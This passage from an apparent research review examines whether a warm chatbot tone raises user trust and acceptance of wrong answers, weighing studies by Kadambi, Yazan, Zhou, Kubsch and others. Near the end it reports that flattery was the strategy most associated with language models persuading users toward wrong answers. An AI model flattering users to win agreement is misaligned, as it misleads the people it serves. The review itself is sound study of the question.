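The evidence for this is indirect. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments by Scott-Sharoni in which participants liked humanlike agents more than robotic ones but followed their advice less. In one experiment, participants had to decide what to do when a restaurant undercharged them. Scott-Sharoni attributes the result to automation bias, here the tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. But humanlike agents aren't necessarily warm, and people can see a robotic agent as more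 objective without seeing a humanlike one as less intelligent.

Warmth might make a chatbot seem less competent, or it might create a halo that makes the chatbot seem more competent. Asking people to rate its competence would help to distinguish these explanations. If warmth does make a chatbot seem less competent, people should reject more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones, and a neutral assistant might sometimes persuade them most.

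### Cues without a stake

Most of these explanations assume that people apply habits from dealing with other people to AI. Kubsch (2026) argues in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that these habits may be sensible among humans and still mislead chatbot users. A person who speaks fluently and confidently risks their reputation, and one who is often confidently wrong loses credibility over time. Listeners can also consider what the speaker has to gain. A confident manner therefore carries some information when the speaker is human.

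Developers, by contrast, train language models towards what users prefer, which is fluent and confident replies. The models therefore produce such replies whether or not the content is correct. Kubsch argues that people's machinery for scrutiny still works, but the cues it relies on are no longer reliable.

Users also have little else to judge the source by. A plain chat has no speaker with a known record on the subject, and users can't trace a claim back to whoever first made it. A citation helps only if it is genuine, and a fabricated one looks just like a real one. Kubsch proposes that readers instead imagine a speaker from the tone of the text and judge that speaker.

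Kubsch illustrates the danger with a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The AI replies that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates some of its energy. This is wrong, because gravity returns all of that energy on the way down. A student who has learned that energy is conserved may feel that something doesn't fit, but accept the answer because the terminology is impressive. The student's knowledge helps only if they act on the doubt. A warm reply might also lead students to dismiss their doubts, through reassurance rather than jargon.

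*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests a different failure, in which AI text may not trigger checks on the source at all, because these checks evolved to track human speakers. A persona's warmth should hardly affect users who never assess the source, but it could greatly affect users who assess an imaginary speaker.

Kubsch's argument is about fluency and confidence, but it plausibly extends to warmth, since a chatbot can produce a friendly tone with almost no effort. The contrast with humans is less sharp than Kubsch makes it, however. Sperber and colleagues point out that people can also project a false image of trustworthiness, and that even trained observers are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour. AI companies also have reputations to lose, although a single wrong answer to one user rarely does them much harm.

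### The case that people are hard to fool

The psychologist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, thinks that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued from evolution that communication survives only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listening usually did harm, listeners would evolve to stop. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, and the dogs can rely on this as a sign of fitness because a sick gazelle can't do it. But baby birds all scream for food, so their mother can't tell from the screams which one needs it most.

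Any model can produce friendliness, so by Mercier's reasoning, people should learn to give it little weight in a chatbot. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he describes mechanisms of "open vigilance" that lead people to reject messages that clash with what they already believe, though they can still accept such messages if they have good arguments or good reason to trust the source.

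Mercier accepts that these mechanisms evolved for a very different world, but argues that the main problem today is that people reject accurate information. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that people usually kept their own answer when an AI correctly contradicted it. Experiments may also exaggerate credulity by using questions that participants don't care about. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues discuss, distracted participants tended to remember false statements such as "A Monishna is a star" as true. When later researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the tendency disappeared. People may likewise check claims about their own medication more carefully than claims about man-eating animals.

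*Under the Influence* (2026) briefly reviews recent studies of human vigilance, which have mixed results. In one, people used advice almost as an ideal reasoner would if it took the adviser's motives into account. In another, people failed to guard against speakers who exploited how listeners would interpret a remark.

Kubsch concedes that Mercier is right about conversation between humans but denies that his argument carries over to AI. To support Kubsch's claim for warmth, researchers would have to show that a friendly tone makes people accept errors they know enough to catch, and that the effect persists after people have had a fair chance to learn that tone is uninformative. Defenders of Mercier's view would have to show that people learn to disregard tone, or that it never affects them much when the answer matters.

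Researchers could test this by giving people a long series of answers, a randomly chosen half of them friendly, and revealing after each one whether it was right. Mercier's view predicts that the friendly answers would lose any advantage as the series went on. Kubsch also cites evidence that people prefer a confident source only until an error shows that its confidence was unwarranted. Revealing the truth only occasionally would be a harder test. The man who takes ibuprofen with his tablets may never connect a later rise in his blood pressure with the chatbot's advice, and if he doesn't, he has no reason to trust its friendliness less.

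## Whether warmth raises trust separately from competence

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied warmth and competence independently in a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 to separate warmth's effect on trust from any halo effect from competence. People met warm but incompetent versions as well as competent but cold ones.

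### Varying both traits in one chatbot

The experiment had 115 participants from the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles area, with an average age of just under 21. For 58 of them, a written instruction set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level, which gave nine combinations. Each person had two exchanges with every combination, 18 in all, on one assigned topic: biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. After each pair of exchanges, they rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7, including how far they trusted it.

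Competence raised trust much more than warmth did. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.31 points, while the same move in warmth raised it by 0.60. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.3, so the effect of warmth is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The warmth instruction raised perceived warmth by 2.83 points, almost as much as the competence instruction raised perceived competence (2.97), so a weak warmth instruction does not explain the gap in trust.

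In the other ratings, competence had more effect than warmth on whether people found the chatbot useful or frustrating, while warmth had more effect on whether they felt close to it or saw it as human.

| Rating | Change from lowest to highest warmth | Change from lowest to highest competence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Frustration | −0.74 | −2.16 |
| Similarity to oneself | +1.03 | +0.77 |
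| Closeness | +0.76 | +0.41 |
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | no detectable effect |

The step from minimal to medium warmth raised trust by 0.54 points, almost all of warmth's total effect. The step from medium to maximal added only about 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though people rated the chatbot another 1.08 points warmer. The second step in competence still raised trust by a detectable 0.34. A cold manner apparently lowers trust in a chatbot somewhat, but making an already friendly chatbot friendlier raises it very little.

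The results of *CompanionSim* (2026) fit this pattern. In an American sample, companion-like behaviour from a chatbot had no significant effect on affective trust (trust based on feeling), and the estimate was slightly negative. But replies that invalidated the user lowered both affective trust and cognitive trust, which is based on judgements of reliability. If trust levels off in this way, Yazan and colleagues could easily have missed an effect, because even their neutral chatbots seemed somewhat warm.

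### What it means that the two traits did not interact

Two traits interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Warmth might, for example, help only a chatbot that already gives good answers, or it might help only a poor one by making up for its mistakes. Kadambi and colleagues found no sign of either (*p* = 0.90). Without an interaction, trust is a simple sum:

trust = baseline + effect of warmth + effect of competence

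Suppose people rate their trust in the coldest, least competent version at 2.5 out of 7. The warmest version with the same competence would then get 3.1. At the highest competence, the coldest version would get 4.8 and the warmest 5.4. Warmth adds 0.6 points in both cases.

Warmth therefore raises trust in an incapable assistant about as much as in a capable one. A capable assistant may deserve the extra trust, but users of an incapable one end up with less well calibrated trust. Still, they would not be badly fooled on average, since people in the example trust the friendly but inept chatbot much less than the cold but able one.

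A high *p*-value doesn't prove that warmth has the same effect for the most and least able versions of the assistant, especially with 58 people. Judging from the standard errors that Kadambi and colleagues report, the difference between these effects has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points, which is larger than the whole effect of warmth. The data fit well with a model that adds the separate effects of warmth and competence, but they are also compatible with warmth helping one version noticeably more than the other.

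The same caution applies to Kadambi and colleagues' claim that high friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, because their test for an interaction between the two traits was not significant (*p* = 0.15). The clearer result is that warmth, unlike competence, made the chatbot seem more human even though every participant knew they were talking to an AI.

People's trust in the chatbot did not detectably differ between personal topics, such as relationships, and impersonal ones, such as cells, though one might expect warmth to matter more for personal topics. People saw the chatbot as more human when they discussed personal topics (4.09 against 3.32). Each topic had only 12 to 16 people in this part of the experiment, so it could have missed a fairly large difference in trust.

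### How much of the effect is a halo

The highest level of warmth also raised participants' ratings of competence by 0.40 points, and the highest level of competence raised their ratings of warmth by 0.86 points. Some of the trust that warmth added could therefore come from a halo effect, in which warmth increased perceived competence.

A rough calculation from these averages suggests how much. Let *a* be the trust that comes with one extra point of perceived warmth, and *b* the trust that comes with one extra point of perceived competence. Then

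2.83*a* + 0.40*b* = 0.60

0.86*a* + 2.97*b* = 2.31

The first equation describes the move from lowest to highest warmth, and the second the same move in competence. Solving them gives *a* ≈ 0.11 and *b* ≈ 0.75. Of the 0.60 points of trust that warmth added, about 0.30 would come from the halo (0.40 × 0.75) and about 0.30 from warmth itself (2.83 × 0.11).

This calculation assumes that trust depends only on these two perceptions and rises linearly with each. It also assumes that the perceptions cause the trust, but people may judge a chatbot competent partly because they already trust it.

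The other 57 participants, who talked to a chatbot that varied in affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding the user's point of view), provide a check on this. The highest level of affective empathy made the chatbot seem 1.31 points warmer but no more competent, and trust did not detectably change. The highest level of cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by 0.80, perceived warmth by only 0.32, and trust by 0.50. The values of *a* and *b* from the first group predict a change in trust of about zero for affective empathy and about 0.6 for cognitive empathy, close to the observed results.

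The argument's first premise, that warmth raises trust separately from competence, therefore holds only in a weak form. When a chatbot goes from cold to very warm, the warmth itself seems to raise trust by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The result for affective empathy indicates that even a large rise in perceived warmth can leave trust unchanged.

### The claim that niceness beats competence

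Popular accounts often give the opposite impression. *Winning Warmth in AI Systems*, a summary by the Technion, an Israeli university, of its own researchers' work, says that "users prefer warmth over competence". It is based on *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice* (Gilad, Amir and Levontin, 2021), a series of studies in which more than 1,600 participants chose between AI systems that differed in warmth and competence. More people chose the warmer system, even when it was clearly less competent.

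But Gilad and colleagues defined a system's warmth by whom it mainly benefits, not by how friendly it seems. They studied "faceless" systems such as navigation apps and recommenders. In one case, participants chose between two systems that recommend car insurance. The first used an algorithm trained on 1,000 insurance plans, and its developers had built it to help people like the participants. The second used a state-of-the-art neural network trained on 1,000,000 plans, and its developers had built it "to help insurance agents make better offers". Most participants chose the first.

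That choice is sensible, because a customer gains little from an excellent algorithm that works for the insurance seller, and a better algorithm might even make things worse. In the American Technion Society's *High-Tech Future*, Gilad explains that users want to know "who the system is accountable to". The participants' preference for a system on their side is good evidence that perceived intentions matter, but it is no evidence that people would prefer a cheerful chatbot to an accurate one.

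*Personalized to Persuade*, a chatbot paper by Yazan and colleagues, also states in its background that warmth influences trust more than competence does. But in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did.

### Games in which a partner can be selfish

Much of the earlier evidence for warmth comes from games with simple computer players, run before people routinely talked to large language models. In *A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust* (Kulms and Kopp, 2018), 80 German students solved a Tetris-like puzzle with a computer partner. In each round, the student advised the computer to place one of two blocks and then placed the other one. One block earned its player 10 points and the other 5. An unselfish computer followed all advice, and a selfish one always took the 10-point block. Some computers placed their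 blocks well, while others placed them so badly that the pair could not reach the shared goal and earn its bonus.

Each student then had four tokens to keep or give to the computer, and every token given doubled in value. Students decided without knowing what the computer would give them, so the gift measures trust through behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 5, gifts averaged 3.23 for unselfish computers and 2.30 for selfish ones, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Skill had almost the same effect, with averages of 3.25 for more skilled computers and 2.28 for less skilled ones.

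Unlike in the chatbot experiment, the two traits interacted. Unselfishness raised the average gift from 2.50 to 4.00 when the computer was skilful. When it was clumsy, the averages were 2.10 and 2.45, a difference that could be due to chance. People may have cared little about good intentions in a computer that ruined the puzzle.

Kulms and Kopp attribute the effect of unselfish play to perceived warmth, because unselfish play no longer predicted gifts once they took warmth ratings into account. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because students rated the computer after deciding on their gift, so those who had given a lot may have rated it more warmly to match. Skilful play also raised perceived warmth at least as much as unselfish play did, so the warmth ratings partly reflected how well the game had gone.

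McKee and colleagues found an even stronger role for warmth in their coin-collecting game. In the first study, of 101 people, each extra unit of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23. In a second study of 99 people, in which nobody could lose points, the figure was 2.63. Perceived competence had the reverse effect, multiplying the odds by 0.78 in the first study and 0.81 in the second, so people tended to prefer the agent that seemed less competent.

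People's stated preferences may not match their actual choices, so McKee and colleagues gave another 301 people a real choice. Each person played one round with an agent, then chose whether to play the next round, for money, with the same agent or alone. The odds ratio for perceived warmth was 2.10, which corresponds to a change from a 50% chance of staying with the agent to a 68% chance. Perceived competence had no detectable relationship with the choice. In all three studies, perceived warmth predicted preferences even after the researchers controlled for participants' scores.

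These results are compatible with those of the chatbot experiment, because competence means something different in the two settings. A competent player in the coin game is good at collecting coins for itself, and a selfish one does so at the other player's expense. One participant wrote that they wanted to download the program's code and erase a selfish agent from the game. A competent chatbot gives its user better answers. An agent's intentions matter most when its interests may conflict with the user's, and most chatbot users probably see no such conflict.

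### Robots and the meaning of trust

How much warmth matters also depends on what researchers count as trust. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do* (2021), Christoforakos and colleagues showed people one-minute videos of Pepper, a humanoid service robot, in a shell game. In the first study, 155 people watched Pepper guess which shell hid an object. It was right either three times out of four or once out of four. In the second, 157 people watched it advise a human player. The warm robot sympathised when the player lost, gave correct advice and cheered when the player won. The cold one belittled the player, gave misleading advice and gloated when the player was fooled.

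Participants answered questions about their faith in the robot, such as whether it would provide the best solution when they were unsure about a decision. They also rated how trustworthy, good, truthful, unbiased and honest it was. The table gives each difference in standard deviations so the two scales can be compared.

| Measure | Skilful robot compared with unskilful | Warm robot compared with cold |
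|---|---|---|
| Faith in its decisions (1 to 7) | 3.03 against 2.10 (0.8 SD) | 3.40 against 2.90 (0.35 SD) |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.23 against 2.70 (0.65 SD) | 3.37 against 2.22 (1.3 SD) |

The robot's skill had more effect than its warmth on whether people would rely on its decisions, but less effect on whether they thought it honest. This comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants. Still, which trait appears to matter more depends on whether researchers measure trustworthiness or faith in the robot's decisions. Relying on a chatbot's answers is closer to having faith in a robot's decisions than to judging it trustworthy.

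The cold robot had also deceived someone on camera, so viewers who called it dishonest were responding to what it did as well as to its cold manner.

### Describing a system as warm

Designers can also suggest warmth by how they describe a system, without changing how it behaves. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 140 people plan a trip with what they believed was a chatbot. Beforehand, participants read that the bot was modelled on a toddler (warm but not competent), a "shrewd travel executive" (competent but not warm), a trained professional (both) or an inexperienced teenager (neither), or they read no description. Customer-support workers secretly wrote the replies in a neutral tone, without knowing what each participant had read.

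Before the conversation, people who had read a warm description of the bot expected more warmth than those who had read a cold one (3.53 against 2.71 out of 5). Afterward, the two groups rated its warmth nearly the same (3.64 against 3.50). The warm description still made people more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85), and they talked to it for about four minutes longer. They did not find it detectably easier to use, or intend to use it more in future.

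People who had read descriptions of the bot as competent were less inclined to keep using it than people who had expected little of it (3.42 against 4.25), probably because they compared it with what they had expected. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 120 people, where scores fell from 4.42 for the bot described as a toddler to 3.35 for the one described as a trained professional. But when 80 other people only read the descriptions and rated their interest in trying the system, describing it as competent raised interest more (from 1.50 to 2.95) than describing it as warm (from 1.96 to 2.48).

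Khadpe and colleagues did not measure trust, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. The results suggest that people soon replace a promise of warmth with their own impression of the system. They also show that claiming competence differs from having it, since the claim lowered people's opinion of the travel bot, whereas actual differences in answer quality had the largest effect on trust in the chatbot experiment.

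### Weak points in the evidence

The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues is the most relevant to current chatbots, but it has weaknesses beyond its small and young sample. Participants saw all nine versions of the chatbot, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be to someone who uses one assistant every day. The instruction that set the chatbot's warmth also listed trustworthiness and sincerity as traits to display. The warm versions may therefore have sounded honest as well as friendly, and the apparent honesty alone could have raised trust.

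Most of these studies also rely on what people say about their trust, which may not match how they behave. Participants generally liked humanlike agents more than robotic ones, but in one of the experiments that Georgia Tech describes, people became less likely over time to cooperate with a humanlike agent, while cooperation with a robotic agent stayed steady. The two studies that measured behaviour with something at stake, the puzzle game and the third coin-collecting study, measured generosity and the choice of a partner. Neither required participants to decide whether an answer was true, as people had to do when Yazan and colleagues gave them wrong answers in *The Decision to Verify*.

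## Whether people accept more wrong answers from a warm assistant and check them less

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers, because people may say they trust a friendly chatbot and still look up everything it tells them. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could consult any source they liked, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

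### One wrong answer in two tones

Each participant used either the warm chatbot or the neutral one for all six questions. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the three questions the chatbot got wrong were chosen at random. The chatbot's answer was already on the screen when participants reached a question, and afterwards they had to say which option it had chosen, so few can have missed it. The bonus was only £0.10 per question, so little was at stake.

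The researchers looked for questions on which search results conflict. One was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, which did so in a 2001 study. When the chatbot was wrong, it named Asian elephants, which passed a similar test in 2006 and became more famous for it.

| Part of the reply | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
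|---|---|---|
| Opening | No greeting | "Amazing question!" |
| Answer | Asian elephants, in plain wording, with links to sources | Asian elephants, with the same content plus emojis and emotional words |
| Closing | No offer | An offer to explore the topic further, ending "I'd be happy to dive in with you!" |

### What doubling the odds means

Participants chose the chatbot's wrong answer more often when the chatbot was warm. Yazan and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the coefficient for warmth was 0.72 (*p* = .030). This coefficient is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would accept a wrong answer (*e*^0.72 ≈ 2.05).

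An odds ratio of 2.05 less than doubles the chance of accepting a wrong answer, because odds compare the chance of accepting an answer with the chance of rejecting it. Someone who accepts half of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers has odds of 1 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 2.05 raises the share accepted to 67%. The same odds ratio would raise a share of 20% to 34%, and a share of 80% to 89%.

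Even these figures describe a single person with fixed tendencies. People in the experiment varied greatly in how readily they agreed with the chatbot, and this variation makes the change in the group's average smaller than the change for each member. By a standard approximation, a group that accepted 50% of wrong answers from the neutral chatbot would accept about 63% from the warm one.

The estimate is also imprecise. The table shows it alongside the estimates for right answers and for all answers combined, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

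| Chatbot's answers | Coefficient for warmth | *p* | Odds ratio for agreeing | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.72 | .030 | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 |
| Right | 0.66 | .057 | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 |
| All | 0.47 | .077 | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 |

The combined coefficient is smaller than both of the others, probably because questions differ. On some, people readily accept the right answer and reject the wrong one, and on others they do the opposite. When the analysis pools right and wrong answers, these differences cancel out and become unexplained noise, which shrinks the coefficients in this type of model.

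### A general lean towards agreement

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. They call this more consequential than a general effect, because it suggests that warmth influences people exactly when the chatbot misleads them.

Warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost as much as it raised agreement with wrong ones, although only one of the two *p*-values is below the conventional cut-off of .05. The coefficients differ by 0.06, with a margin of error of roughly 0.9. These results don't support the reading that warmth specifically hid errors, because agreement with wrong answers should then have risen clearly more than agreement with right ones.

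In signal detection terms, people seem to have lowered their threshold for accepting an answer (*c*). Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d′*) showed no visible change, though the margin of error could have hidden one.

Explanations can have a similar effect to a warm tone, although they at least give the reader something to evaluate. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations make people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, while sources increase reliance on right answers and reduce it on wrong ones.

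It is also possible that the warm chatbot had no effect. Yazan and colleagues tested warmth in eight main analyses of agreement, accuracy and checking, and only one gave a *p*-value below .05. Eight independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. These tests overlap, so the true figure is somewhat different. However, the researchers had predicted more agreement with the warm chatbot, and all three estimates of agreement were in that direction.

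### Why accuracy hardly changed

The accuracy results don't clearly show that people accepted more wrong answers from the warm chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, users of the warm version were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.75, *p* = .35). Over all six questions, they were, if anything, slightly more accurate (odds ratio 1.20, *p* = .23).

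This is partly because people who reject a wrong answer don't always find the right one. Each question had four options, and the researchers took the wrong ones from common misleading search results. A participant who doubted the elephants could still pick another wrong animal. In that case, agreeing with the chatbot doesn't make the result worse, since the participant would have been wrong anyway. The same readiness to agree helps whenever the chatbot is right.

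The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a warm tone does elsewhere. A nurse who rejects a wrong drug dose can usually look up the correct one, so each additional error she accepts matters more. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, and people who readily agree with an assistant come to less harm when it is usually right.

Perceived difficulty affected agreement much more than warmth did. After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. A rating one standard deviation higher cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 6.5. It reduced acceptance of right answers nearly as much, so this suspicion also did little to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

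Familiarity with AI helped more. People who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not detectably less accurate when it was right.

### Who checked

According to the browser log, 82 of the 199 participants opened websites other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 did so on some questions but not others. Checking seems to have depended more on people's existing habits than on the particular answer.

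Warmth did not predict any of the three measures of checking. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means people did less of that activity.

| What participants did | Odds ratio for the warm chatbot | *p* | Odds ratio for one standard deviation more trust in chatbots | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a non-AI website | 0.55 | .50 | 0.07 | < .001 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.27 | .75 | 0.31 | .003 |
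| Asked the chatbot a further question | 0.49 | .39 | 2.69 | .032 |

The result for warmth is weak evidence that tone has no effect on checking, because the study could have missed a moderate drop. The 95% range for the odds ratio of opening a website runs from about 0.1 to about 3. The range for the group average is narrower because people's habits differed so much, but it is still wide. If users of the neutral chatbot checked half of its answers on websites, users of the warm one might check anywhere from about a third to nearly 60%.

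Trust was much more clearly related to checking. People who trusted chatbots were far less likely to open a website and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Users who do this may feel they are being careful, even though they are consulting the same source again.

Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something participants had before the experiment, but they measured it afterwards. By then, people who had looked up the answers may have found that the chatbot was often wrong and trusted chatbots less as a result, which could explain some of the link between low trust and checking. The warm chatbot could also have raised trust before it was measured. Because the analyses hold trust constant, their estimates of warmth's effect would leave out any reduction in checking caused by that added trust.

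Opening more websites was not associated with higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suspect that participants started from the chatbot's answer and stopped once they found a single page that agreed with it. Such pages were easy to find for several of the questions. The chatbots supplied links with every answer, but those links made up only about 1% of the websites participants opened.

Yazan and colleagues suggest asking a second AI to verify answers, but the evidence for this is thin. Participants who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than those who used fewer. However, individual participants were no more accurate on questions where they used more sources than they usually did. The higher accuracy may be due to other differences between people who consult several AI tools and people who don't.

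The log recorded which tab was active but not what people read there, and it would have missed anything they did in a separate browser. Most of those who abandoned the survey did so after learning that they had to install the extension, so the remaining participants may be unusually relaxed about being tracked, and may also be more trusting in general.

### Whether people notice the influence

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth works "subconsciously". Their main evidence is the answers to an open question at the end, which asked participants how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned its warmth. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four held it against the chatbot, including one who said it was often wrong despite its "very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

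This is suggestive, but people leave many things out of a short answer. The question did not mention tone, and each participant had met only one version of the chatbot, so they had no other tone to compare it with. Participants did perceive the warmth, since those who used the warm chatbot rated it as warmer than others rated the neutral one. They may have missed its influence on their choices, but the question was not designed to test that.

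The researchers also propose that when the chatbot is wrong, people become uncertain because its answer conflicts with other sources, and the friendly tone then makes them more likely to believe the chatbot. If this were right, warmth should matter more for wrong answers than for right ones, but its estimated effects on the two were nearly equal. Warmth should also matter most for people who had looked at other sources, because only they would have seen the conflict.

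Researchers could test the claim more directly by telling some users beforehand that the chatbot's friendliness has nothing to do with its accuracy. If those users still agreed with it more than with a neutral chatbot, while denying that its tone had affected them, the claim would be much better supported.

### Greetings before an unseen answer

An earlier experiment isolates the general lean towards agreement by hiding the answers. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with AI agents. Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. They earned points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up.

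Each person played with two agents that used the same expressions of confidence, but one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". Because everyone played with both, differences between cautious and trusting players could not distort the comparison.

The greetings raised perceived warmth by about 33%, perceived competence by 8% and reliance by only 1.7%. All three changes were statistically significant. The individual greetings varied:

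| Greeting | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2% | +7.3% | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8% | +15.3% | +2.5% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8% | +10.4% | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5% | +2.8% | +0.1% |

People's behavior thus changed very little when an agent's perceived warmth changed a lot. How confident a reply sounded mattered far more. In a second experiment, another 50 people each played with a generally confident agent and a generally hesitant one. They relied on the confident agent about 95% of the time when it used its surest expressions, and on the hesitant agent about 10% of the time when it used its least sure ones.

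Zhou and colleagues also found that perceived competence explained 33% of the variance in reliance, while perceived warmth explained 7% and perceived human-likeness 6%. These shares overlap. All three perceptions, along with differences between individual players, explained only 34%, so perceived warmth adds almost nothing to a prediction of reliance that already includes perceived competence. This fits a halo effect better than a direct effect of warmth.

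The paper's summary says that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent. That figure compares players with different opinions of the agent, so it does not measure the effect of a greeting. Players also rated the agent after the game, so some may have called it competent because they had chosen to rely on it.

The game only loosely resembles ordinary chatbot use. Players could not judge whether an answer was plausible, which is the main way people catch errors. They also could not check answers, and their points did not affect their pay. The very small effect therefore does not reliably show how much a greeting matters when people can read the answer.

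*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) later reused the method in a larger study of 985 people, testing whether Americans rely more on an assistant that talks the way they do. The participants, who spoke African American English or used queer slang, watched short videos and then answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They could accept the assistant's suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

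Speakers of African American English relied slightly less on an assistant that used their dialect than on one that used standard English. Users of queer slang felt a stronger sense that the slang-using assistant was present with them, and one enjoyed "being called diva", but they did not rely on it more. An assistant can evidently feel closer to people without gaining influence over their choices. Some participants, however, found the imitation mocking. Both assistants in each comparison also used warm phrases, so the comparisons test familiarity more than warmth.

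### A friendly colleague and an official voice

Much larger differences appear in a study of community health workers in rural India. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 workers mock-ups of four chatbots and asked whether they would follow the advice, half of which was wrong. One chatbot spoke as a friendly fellow worker and told stories about colleagues. Another reported what most local workers do, a third was neutral, and the last cited health department guidelines in a formal style.

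The published percentages correspond to the following counts, which combine routine questions with harder ones.

| Chatbot | Would follow right advice | Would follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly colleague | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| What most workers do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

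The workers were about as willing to follow right advice from the friendly colleague as from the neutral chatbot, but they followed nearly all of the colleague's wrong advice. This means they had largely stopped telling good advice from bad, not that they had become more inclined to agree in general.

Their interviews suggest that they also thought less about it. One worker said that when the friendly chatbot confirmed something familiar, "I didn't stop to think." Another said that the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew, which was how she spotted the mistake. A third had never heard the false advice that a child who misses a vaccine at nine months should not get it later, but she accepted it because the chatbot told her that a colleague had advised the same.

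Her reason shows why the result is weak evidence about warmth by itself. The friendly chatbot was pleasant, but it also offered testimony from a local colleague, which would be real evidence if it were true. The official chatbot made claims about guidelines, which the workers could compare with their training. Either difference might explain the results even if tone had no effect. The groups were also small, and the workers only said what they would do. Nonetheless, 53 of the 61 workers preferred the friendly colleague when they compared it with another chatbot, so the version they liked best was also the one whose errors they accepted most.

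Calling an AI a companion seems to matter less than having it speak as a colleague. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 604 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*). Participants then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, but they agreed with Theta about as often as people who saw no video (76.6% of the time versus 75.8%).

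People in all groups agreed less with replies in which Theta contradicted itself, for example by saying that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned. The drop was largest among those who had watched the machine video. They agreed with 57% of the inconsistent replies, compared with an average of 62% across the groups. A less personal view of AI may therefore help people notice faults. However, the video changed how people thought about language models, while Theta's tone was the same for everyone.

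### Spoken answers and longer conversations

Comparable evidence for voice assistants seems to be missing. *Building Trust Through Voice* (2024) examines whether an assistant's tone of voice makes it more attractive, and whether attractiveness leads to trust. Neither attractiveness nor trust shows whether people would accept a false answer in a warm voice. This is worth testing separately because listeners can't reread a spoken answer or click on its sources.

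People may also behave differently once they have had time to learn how reliable an assistant is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed a series of reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

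People therefore did not learn to discount a bad adviser from experience alone. They needed to find out when it was wrong, and in everyday use they often don't. Jones and colleagues did not vary the model's warmth, but in the conversations they analysed, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. The models may have flattered people who were already starting to agree, so an experiment would have to assign flattery at random to show that it persuades people.

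## Whether warmth makes advice more persuasive

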